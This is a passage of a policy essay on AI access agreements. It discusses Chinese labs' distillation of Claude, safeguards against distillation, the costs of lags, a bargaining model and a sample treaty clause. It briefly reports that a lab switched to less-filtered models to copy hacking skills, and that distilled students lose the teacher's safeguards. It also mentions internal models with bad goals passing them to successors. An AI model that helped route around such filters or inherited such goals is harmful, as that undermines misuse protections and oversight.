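| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273, during ten days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

Not all of these exchanges were training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected. The June and September figures for Alibaba also cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

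The American government has also accused Chinese companies of distillation. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, said the Chinese government probably knew, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

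Moonshot denied it. An executive, Huang Zhenxin, attributed K3's gains to original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻) reports that a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a Guinness record, since K3 came out on 15 July, two weeks after Fable came out on 1 July. Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June before Anthropic switched it off, but the objection is still a good one. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Other researchers pointed to the lack of published evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

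The agencies' warning has other problems with dates. It says that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Anthropic's more detailed account of Moonshot's campaign mentions the Opus models but not Fable. The evidence that Moonshot collected a lot of Claude's output is therefore much stronger than the evidence that K3 owes its capabilities to Fable 5.

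China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Foreign Ministry credited Chinese progress to self-reliance, though its spokesperson had not read the American reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic and the agencies agree. They object to the fake accounts, the scale and the breach of the companies' terms.

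### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

Estimates of how much Chinese developers gained from distillation range from almost everything to fairly little. The agencies infer from the size of the campaigns that distillation was central, though the size shows only that the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and autonomous work with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it hasn't published how large the gains were.

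Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest models are also often awkward to distill from, and open-weight models can replace them for some purposes. Lambert, who works on open models, also has a stake in the debate.

Epoch AI takes a position in between. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI thinks distillation cuts a tenfold computing disadvantage several-fold but probably doesn't remove it. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot's progress came mostly from copying, losing that computing shouldn't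 slow it down so much.

Epoch's view seems the most plausible, but no one appears to have published the test that would settle the matter, which is to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the results. The Chinese cases are also an optimistic guide for a recipient, because these companies had experienced researchers, large clusters and strong base models before they distilled anything. A country that has closed its frontier programme would gradually lose all of these.

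### Adding up the delays

Suppose the supplied model trails the frontier by L months, and the recipient needs d months to collect its answers and train a student on them. By the time the student is ready, the frontier has moved on by another d months. If the recipient's own research adds the equivalent of x months of frontier progress, then:

student's lag = L + d − x

If the student doesn't fully match its teacher, x is negative.

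There are some clues about d. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so collection can start almost at once. Z.ai collected data in June and July and announced GLM-5.3 in August, which suggests that d is one or two months if that data went into the model. But GLM-5.3 reused an existing base model, and Epoch AI's essay allows about three months for a new training run, not counting the time needed to work out what to do.

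With L at six months and d at three, a student that matches its teacher trails the frontier by nine months. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is 10.5 points, compared with seven for the supplied model. The recipient would have spent money and effort on a model worse than the one it could already use. If it repeated the process with each new teacher, it would stay nine months behind. Its student beats the supplied model only if x is more than three months, and reaches the frontier only if x is at least nine months.

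Changing L moves the student by the same amount. A three-month lag would put it six months behind, and a one-year lag would put it fifteen months behind. A supplier worried about copying therefore has a reason to ask for a longer lag, though this only weakens the teacher and doesn't stop the recipient from using it. Lengthening the lag also helps only up to a point, because the best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind and anyone may train on many of them. Once L is well beyond four months, the recipient has a better teacher available for free.

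A recipient might still want the student, because it would own the weights. The supplier couldn't read the requests that ministries sent to the student, or withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June. However, Anthropic found that a teacher's safeguards don't carry over to distilled models, and that these models can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

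Restricting the use of a model hinders distillation more than delaying access to it does. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had never sold to the public. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the filters spoiled the results, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which it considered less protected. An old model with weak filters may therefore be more attractive to distil than a new one with strong filters, so a supplier should update the safeguards on last year's model before delivering it.

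### What the safeguards cost an honest recipient

The simplest contractual safeguard is to forbid the recipient from training on the supplied model's outputs. American companies already forbid using their models' outputs to train competing models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* criticizes this from an investor's point of view. Western developers may train on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models but not on those of GPT or Claude. A total ban would stop some harmless projects. A health ministry might want a small model that sorts patient notes on clinic computers with no internet connection, and the natural way to make one is distillation, which trains the small model on the larger one's outputs. The agreement could allow distilled models built for a named task, or any distilled model that scores below the best open-weight model.

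Usage monitoring would catch some breaches of such a ban, but it reduces the recipient's privacy, as capability filters do, and it produces false alarms. The American agencies advise companies to look for unusually heavy use, especially by new accounts. A tax authority that connected all its offices in one week would fit that description.

An honest recipient has more to fear from the response to an alarm than from the monitoring itself. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected accounts, so that the copied data is less useful. If the suspicion is wrong, a hospital could be getting deliberately worse answers without knowing it. A requirement to give notice of every blocked request should therefore also cover suspected distillation, with a right of appeal.

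Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model less useful to everyone. A doctor or auditor who sees only the answer can't check how the model reached it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that summaries can leave out important steps and introduce errors. These drawbacks seem large for the modest protection that hiding provides, since a student can recover a lot through its own reinforcement learning. The supplier could show the full reasoning to a few named users, such as the recipient's safety regulator, and give everyone else summaries.

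Verifying users is the easiest measure for a recipient government, which can supply a list of its hospitals and ministries. It would be more of a burden for small firms and individuals. It works badly against determined black-market intermediaries. Uren describes some who forge identity documents for Chinese customers or recruit real people in poor countries to pass the checks. Verification also does nothing if the recipient's own government is behind the distillation, because every account would really belong to the agency that registered it.

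### Would distilling break the promise?

Whether distillation counts as frontier development depends on how the agreement defines it, and the most common definition would miss it. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so for the 32-billion-parameter student:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

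That is about 130,000 times less than the 10^26 operations at which California's law applies. Inspectors watching for huge training runs would not notice it. Counting the base model's training as well would help, but the recipient may have downloaded the base model from someone else.

A definition based on capability would catch more. If the student stays below the supplied model, the recipient has a cheaper copy of a model it was already entitled to use, which is hard to call frontier development. If the student beats the supplied model across the board, then x must be greater than d, and the recipient has done substantial research of its own. Inspectors could test for this by running both models on the same private benchmarks, without proving where the training data came from. They would have to allow for students that combine the supplied model's answers with a better open-weight base,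 since a recipient could easily beat a very old supplied model that way.

A country that builds a large reinforcement learning operation to improve its student models keeps the staff and equipment it would need to restart a frontier programme, even if those models all turn out mediocre. This is probably the supplier's best argument for treating large-scale distillation as a breach. The agreement could permit fine-tuning up to a stated amount of computing power and require the recipient to declare anything larger.

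A supplier would at least have a stronger remedy than Washington has had against the Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, Washington had not put any of those companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Under an access guarantee, the supplier could suspend access to its models. But that would also cut off schools and hospitals for something a single laboratory did, so a better first penalty would be to suspend the laboratory's accounts and make it hand over the student model for testing.

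## How long a lag could both sides accept?

A recipient won't accept a lag so long that it would do better without the agreement, and a supplier won't accept one so short that it would lose more by sharing than it would gain from the recipient's restraint. Both sides could accept any lag between the supplier's minimum and the recipient's maximum, but if the minimum is longer than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

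The lags below start on the day a developer's staff first use a model for real work. By that measure, the public gets most capabilities after one to four months, and open-weight models match them after roughly four to ten months. In the examples, the lag for open-weight models is seven months.

### What the recipient could do instead

The cheapest alternative to guaranteed access is to download open-weight models. *The great AI game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, calls the ability of these models to catch up within months the great equaliser "for now". Abecassis and colleagues explain that this might end because security agencies in the leading countries will probably press developers to keep models private once open ones become useful as weapons. A recipient that expects this should accept a longer lag today. Ordinary subscriptions are usually better than open weights,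 but a government that wants the recipient to sign an access agreement can restrict them.

A rival supplier is another alternative. Forethought's essay on middle powers argues that China is the only credible one for American allies, and that the threat to switch would have to include selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. The essay acknowledges that this is far outside what allied politicians would consider. Chatham House describes the opposite strategy, in which a country commits fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access. That may win a good first offer, but it leaves the country without a competing offer to bargain with when the terms come up for renewal.

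The recipient could also build a frontier model with other states. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for some three million advanced chips and their data centres. The project might produce a rough model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first computers came online, and a frontier model after about two years. Leicht gives these figures only as orders of magnitude and doesn't expect the project to happen. It would depend on American chips and, at first, on American coding agents, so the supplier could obstruct the recipient's main alternative to a deal.

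### What the supplier needs time for

The supplier's government wants to see new models first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that American agencies have tested Mythos for cyber-defence and espionage, and that in one government test it found flaws in classified systems within hours. Leicht adds in *Cut Off* that an intelligence agency would like to know which of its secret hacking methods a model is about to expose.

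Commercial pressure limits this head start. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, objected to the 90-day review in a draft of the June 2026 executive order but praised the final 30-day limit because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases". The longest head start American companies would tolerate therefore seems to be between one and three months.

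Suppliers also need time to prepare for misuse and to earn back their costs. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if an equivalent open-weight model always followed each American model by four months, Americans would have four months to prepare for each dangerous capability and to sell each model before a free equivalent appeared. An access guarantee would harm the supplier much less than an open-weight equivalent would, because the recipient pays for the service and the supplier's filters stay in place. Distillation is also a worry, but limiting use hinders it more than delaying access does.

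A supplier short of chips would prefer a longer lag. Leicht points out that running the newest model gets more expensive with each generation, while last year's level of capability gets cheaper.

These needs overlap, so the longest one sets the supplier's minimum lag. Two or three months would cover testing, the government's review and a first round of security fixes. Protection against biological misuse could take years, which is a reason to treat it separately.

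### Are lags good in themselves?

So far a lag has been a cost that the recipient bears for the supplier's benefit. Some researchers think that delay benefits everyone.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that nobody can permanently stop a dangerous AI ability from spreading, because costs fall. The first model with the ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a gaming chip may be enough. Toner therefore proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to prepare power and water companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by starting it sooner. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short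 if progress is very fast and several threats arrive together.

Developers may not be using the time well so far. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic's small group of partners with OpenAI's broader tiers of access, and finds that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. Toner's argument also supports delaying access for potential attackers but not for a recipient's defenders, who need the new model while the buffer lasts.

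*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models is itself dangerous. A developer uses its internal model to help build the next one. If the internal model has bad goals or serves only a few people, its successor may inherit that flaw, and by the time anyone reviews the successor for release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying the release doesn't prevent this. It also leaves a few people with abilities that the rest of society hasn't seen and can't prepare for, and it deprives outside researchers of a tool for making AI safer.

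The author accepts several counter-arguments:

- Delay probably does reduce misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, and biological risks may favour the attacker more than cyber risks do.
- Public models speed up other developers, who can automate their research with them or distil them. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest cost of early release.
- Delaying releases may be a step towards delaying internal use or development, which the author would welcome.
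- A policy of always keeping public models well behind might be the best protection against misuse for some years, because defenders would have the largest possible lead. It would be expensive and hard to sustain, and a sudden jump in public capability could then catch society unprepared.

The author leans towards early release but is far from confident. The case for a short lag is stronger for an access guarantee than for general release, because a recipient with no frontier programme won't use the model to race. But the author also thinks that giving models to a few chosen outsiders loses most of the benefits of release. Giving a foreign ministry early access would reduce the concentration of power a little and do much less for public awareness.

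### Two negotiations

The formula for the value of an older model can be turned into a bargaining range. Let L be the guaranteed lag, W the lag of open-weight models, and h the half-life of competitive value, all in months. For any L shorter than W:

recipient's gain = C × (2^(−L/h) − 2^(−W/h)) + S − K

supplier's gain = G − D × (2^(−L/h) − 2^(−W/h))

C is the newest model's competitive value to the recipient, on a scale where that model's total value is 100. S is the value of reliability, support and security. K is what the recipient gives up by signing, such as a place in a joint project. G is what the supplier gains from the recipient's restraint and anything else the recipient brings, and D is the damage to the supplier from sharing with no lag. The formula omits the value of lasting uses such as translation, because open-weight models provide it anyway. If L is longer than W, the bracket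 is zero, since the recipient can use the open-weight model where it is better.

The strong recipient in this example makes parts that the supplier's chip industry needs, has a large financial sector and could take part in a serious joint project. The weak recipient wants AI mainly for schools and clinics and could never have built a frontier model. All the values are invented, including seven months for W and six months for h.

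| | Strong recipient | Weak recipient | Weak recipient, with support added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive value, C | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Given up by signing, K | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability and support, S | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Damage to supplier, D | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain to supplier, G | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Recipient's longest lag | 3.6 months | 4.5 months | No fixed limit |
| Supplier's shortest lag | 2.2 months | 5.2 months | 6.1 months |
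| Possible agreement | 2.2 to 3.6 months | None | 6.1 months or more |

The strong recipient needs the bracket to be at least (20 − 5) / 70, or 0.21, which means a lag of at most 3.6 months. The supplier can accept a bracket of at most 20 / 60, or 0.33, which means a lag of at least 2.2 months. Both could therefore accept a lag between 2.2 and 3.6 months, and they might settle on three months.

With the weak recipient, the supplier gains too little to offer a lag that the recipient would accept, so a deal would require changing something other than the lag. If the recipient offered a data-centre site with cheap power that was worth two more points to the supplier, the supplier's minimum lag would fall to 3.8 months and a deal would become possible.

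The supplier could instead add support, which would reduce its own gain by one point. It might connect the model to hospital systems, host it securely and sign an enforceable contract to keep it running. S is then larger than K, so the recipient gains even if the guaranteed model is worse than a free one. With a nine-month lag, the recipient would use open-weight models where capability matters and the supplier's model where a failure would be serious. The recipient gains only one point, though, and support for a badly outdated model would be worth less.

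The range also depends on how far the alternatives are behind the frontier. If open weights were only four months behind, the strong recipient's range would be 0.3 to 1.5 months, which would leave most developers too little time to test a model. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and W rose to ten months, the range would be 3.8 to 5.5 months.

Ordinary subscriptions matter even more. If a state that refused to sign could still count on buying public models about three months after first use, the strong recipient would accept a lag of at most 0.7 months. The supplier's position therefore depends partly on threatening to restrict sales to states that don't sign, because without that threat it would be selling mostly reliability. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing for coercion in this way.

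### A sample clause

This clause is for the strong recipient and a three-month lag.

1. A joint technical office keeps a private set of tests and a fixed scale. Each side appoints half the staff, and an outside chair breaks ties. For every two points on the scale, the office records the day on which a developer in the supplier's territory began real use of a model at that level, meaning a week of use by at least 50 employees.
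2. The supplier provides a finished model at that level within three months, and no later than the day ordinary customers can use one. The recipient gets the tools and reasoning time with which the model reached that level, and an agreed amount of capacity.
3. Named defensive agencies that meet agreed security standards get access on the same day as the first outside organisation in the supplier's country, and within two months at the latest.
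4. The supplier may cap skills in building cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each cap lapses after six months unless the office finds that a specific danger remains. The supplier may add another field alone for 30 days, and after that only with the recipient's consent.
5. When an open-weight model reaches any level, capped or not, the supplier provides that level within 14 days.
6. If the frontier rises by more than 14 points in a year, the three months shrink in proportion, but never below one month.
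7. The supplier may suspend a user or a function for a specific security reason that it gives in writing, and not over any other dispute. Suspensions may total at most 60 days for each model, and the previous model stays available.
8. If the supplier is late, a third party pays the recipient from a deposit, and the payment grows with each day and each missing point. After 60 days the recipient may resume frontier development and receives the key to a fallback model already stored on its territory.

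The scale stays fixed until both sides agree to replace it, so a recalculation can't change who is in breach. The 50-employee rule determines when the lag period starts, so the two sides don't have to argue over what counts as deployment. Because the supplier also promises tools and capacity, it can't meet the deadline with a throttled model.

Defensive agencies get a shorter lag because their work loses value fastest. In return, they must meet the security standards. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that access at the level of Anthropic's Glasswing programme would require checks on a firm's cyber-defences and its ties to China, probably under rules that Washington writes.

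The expiry dates stop the caps from becoming permanent through neglect. The supplier gives up little with automatic release, and the recipient gets a supported version of what it could download, without having to run a huge model itself.

Adjusting the lag to how fast the frontier advances keeps the gap at about 3.5 points. If the frontier rose by 28 points in a year, the lag would fall to six weeks.

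The limit on suspensions covers unrelated disputes because they can disrupt technology agreements. According to Leicht in the same interview, one such agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble after Washington brought food safety standards into the talks. The fallback model doesn't need to be better than the best open-weight model, so the supplier risks little by storing it abroad. The advantage for the recipient is that its existing software would already work with the fallback model.

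### A jump, a hidden model and a cut-off

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Under the clause, the recipient's defensive agencies would have had it on 7 April, with the first American partners, instead of waiting another 56 days. The supplier could have met its general obligation on 23 April with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about as capable overall as Mythos Preview. The supplier could also have kept Mythos Preview's attack skills capped until August, or longer if the office agreed.

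The adjustment for speed works less well here. If a jump added ten points to the 14 gained in a normal year, the lag would fall to 1.75 months just when the supplier most wanted to be careful. The caps would still cover the most dangerous skills, but a supplier might reasonably ask the office to exclude single large jumps from the calculation.

In the earlier example, a developer starts using a model on 1 January and hides it until 1 May. The recipient should have had that level of capability on 1 April. Because the recipient gets the model no later than ordinary customers do, the supplier gains only one month by hiding it, and the deposit pays for that month if the office later finds the true date. If the developer never releases the model and nobody discovers it, the recipient waits until an open-weight model catches up, around August, and loses all the extra capability it signed for.

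The June 2026 directive is a natural test of how these terms would handle a cut-off. The Commerce Secretary's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the supplier would have been in breach on the first day. With a proper written reason, the 19 days without Fable 5 would have been within the 60-day limit, and the recipient would have kept the previous model. A promise of equal treatment alone wouldn't have helped, since Leicht points out that Americans had lost Fable 5 too. The restriction on Mythos 5 lasted longer. Counting from 12 June, the limit would have been reached on 11 August, and foreign partners were apparently still waiting a month later.

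A government determined to cut the recipient off could ignore the clause. The recipient would then have the deposit, the fallback model and the right to resume development, but it would need about two years to produce anything at the frontier.

### The recipient's shrinking leverage

Economists call this a commitment problem. The recipient gives up its programme at the start, while the supplier has to keep its promise every year afterwards and has less to fear from breaking it as time passes. Restarting the programme also gets more expensive. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that each six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the price of a joint project. At that rate, a $500 billion project would cost $1.1 trillion three years after signing.

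Suppose the strong recipient's K and the supplier's G both shrink by 20 percent a year because the recipient has less and less left to give up. After three years, both would fall from 20 to about 10. Under the bargaining formula, the range of lags both sides would accept would rise from 2.2–3.6 months to about 4.2–5.7 months. The supplier could then demand a five-month lag instead of three, and the recipient would still be better off accepting it than leaving.

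The recipient can slow this by keeping leverage that doesn't depend on its AI researchers. A country that makes chipmaking machines or memory chips could deliver them year by year, only while its AI access continues. Leicht would use the same supplies to stop Washington from blocking a joint project's chips. A recipient that has dropped the project can also use them to protect its access. This leverage lasts only until the AI supplier finds another source for those goods.

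Most authors recommend data centres as the remedy. The recipient offers a developer a site and power, and the developer promises access in return. Leicht suggests making the power conditional on that promise, so that a developer that breaks it is left with an expensive building it can't run. Leicht thinks a country that could build a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would have a good chance of such a deal. The developer would also have a reason to lobby its own government against a cut-off. Tom Reed, the interviewer for 80,000 Hours, objected that developers would be powerless if Washington decided to cut off access. Leicht answered that such deals protect ordinary commercial access, and that sensitive models need government cooperation on security as well. The contracts should therefore supplement the treaty.

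The agreement could also let the recipient keep a developer that stays below the best open-weight models. Leicht proposes keeping a company like France's Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies. Its staff would retain some of the skills needed to restart. That would worry the supplier, so inspectors would have to monitor the company's computing power. Renewing the recipient's promise every three years would also help, but only if the recipient still had something to restart.

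Forethought relays a much more drastic proposal to give allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access. No supplier is likely to agree to that, and few would believe an ally that threatened to destroy data centres because a model arrived late.

The weak recipient has no chipmaking machines to withhold and may have no spare electricity to offer. Its best protection is probably a joint treaty with stronger states that releases all of them from their obligations if the supplier breaks its promises to any one of them. It should also ask for as much as possible in the first years, including the deposit, the fallback model and training for its own engineers, because it keeps these even if the supplier later loses interest.
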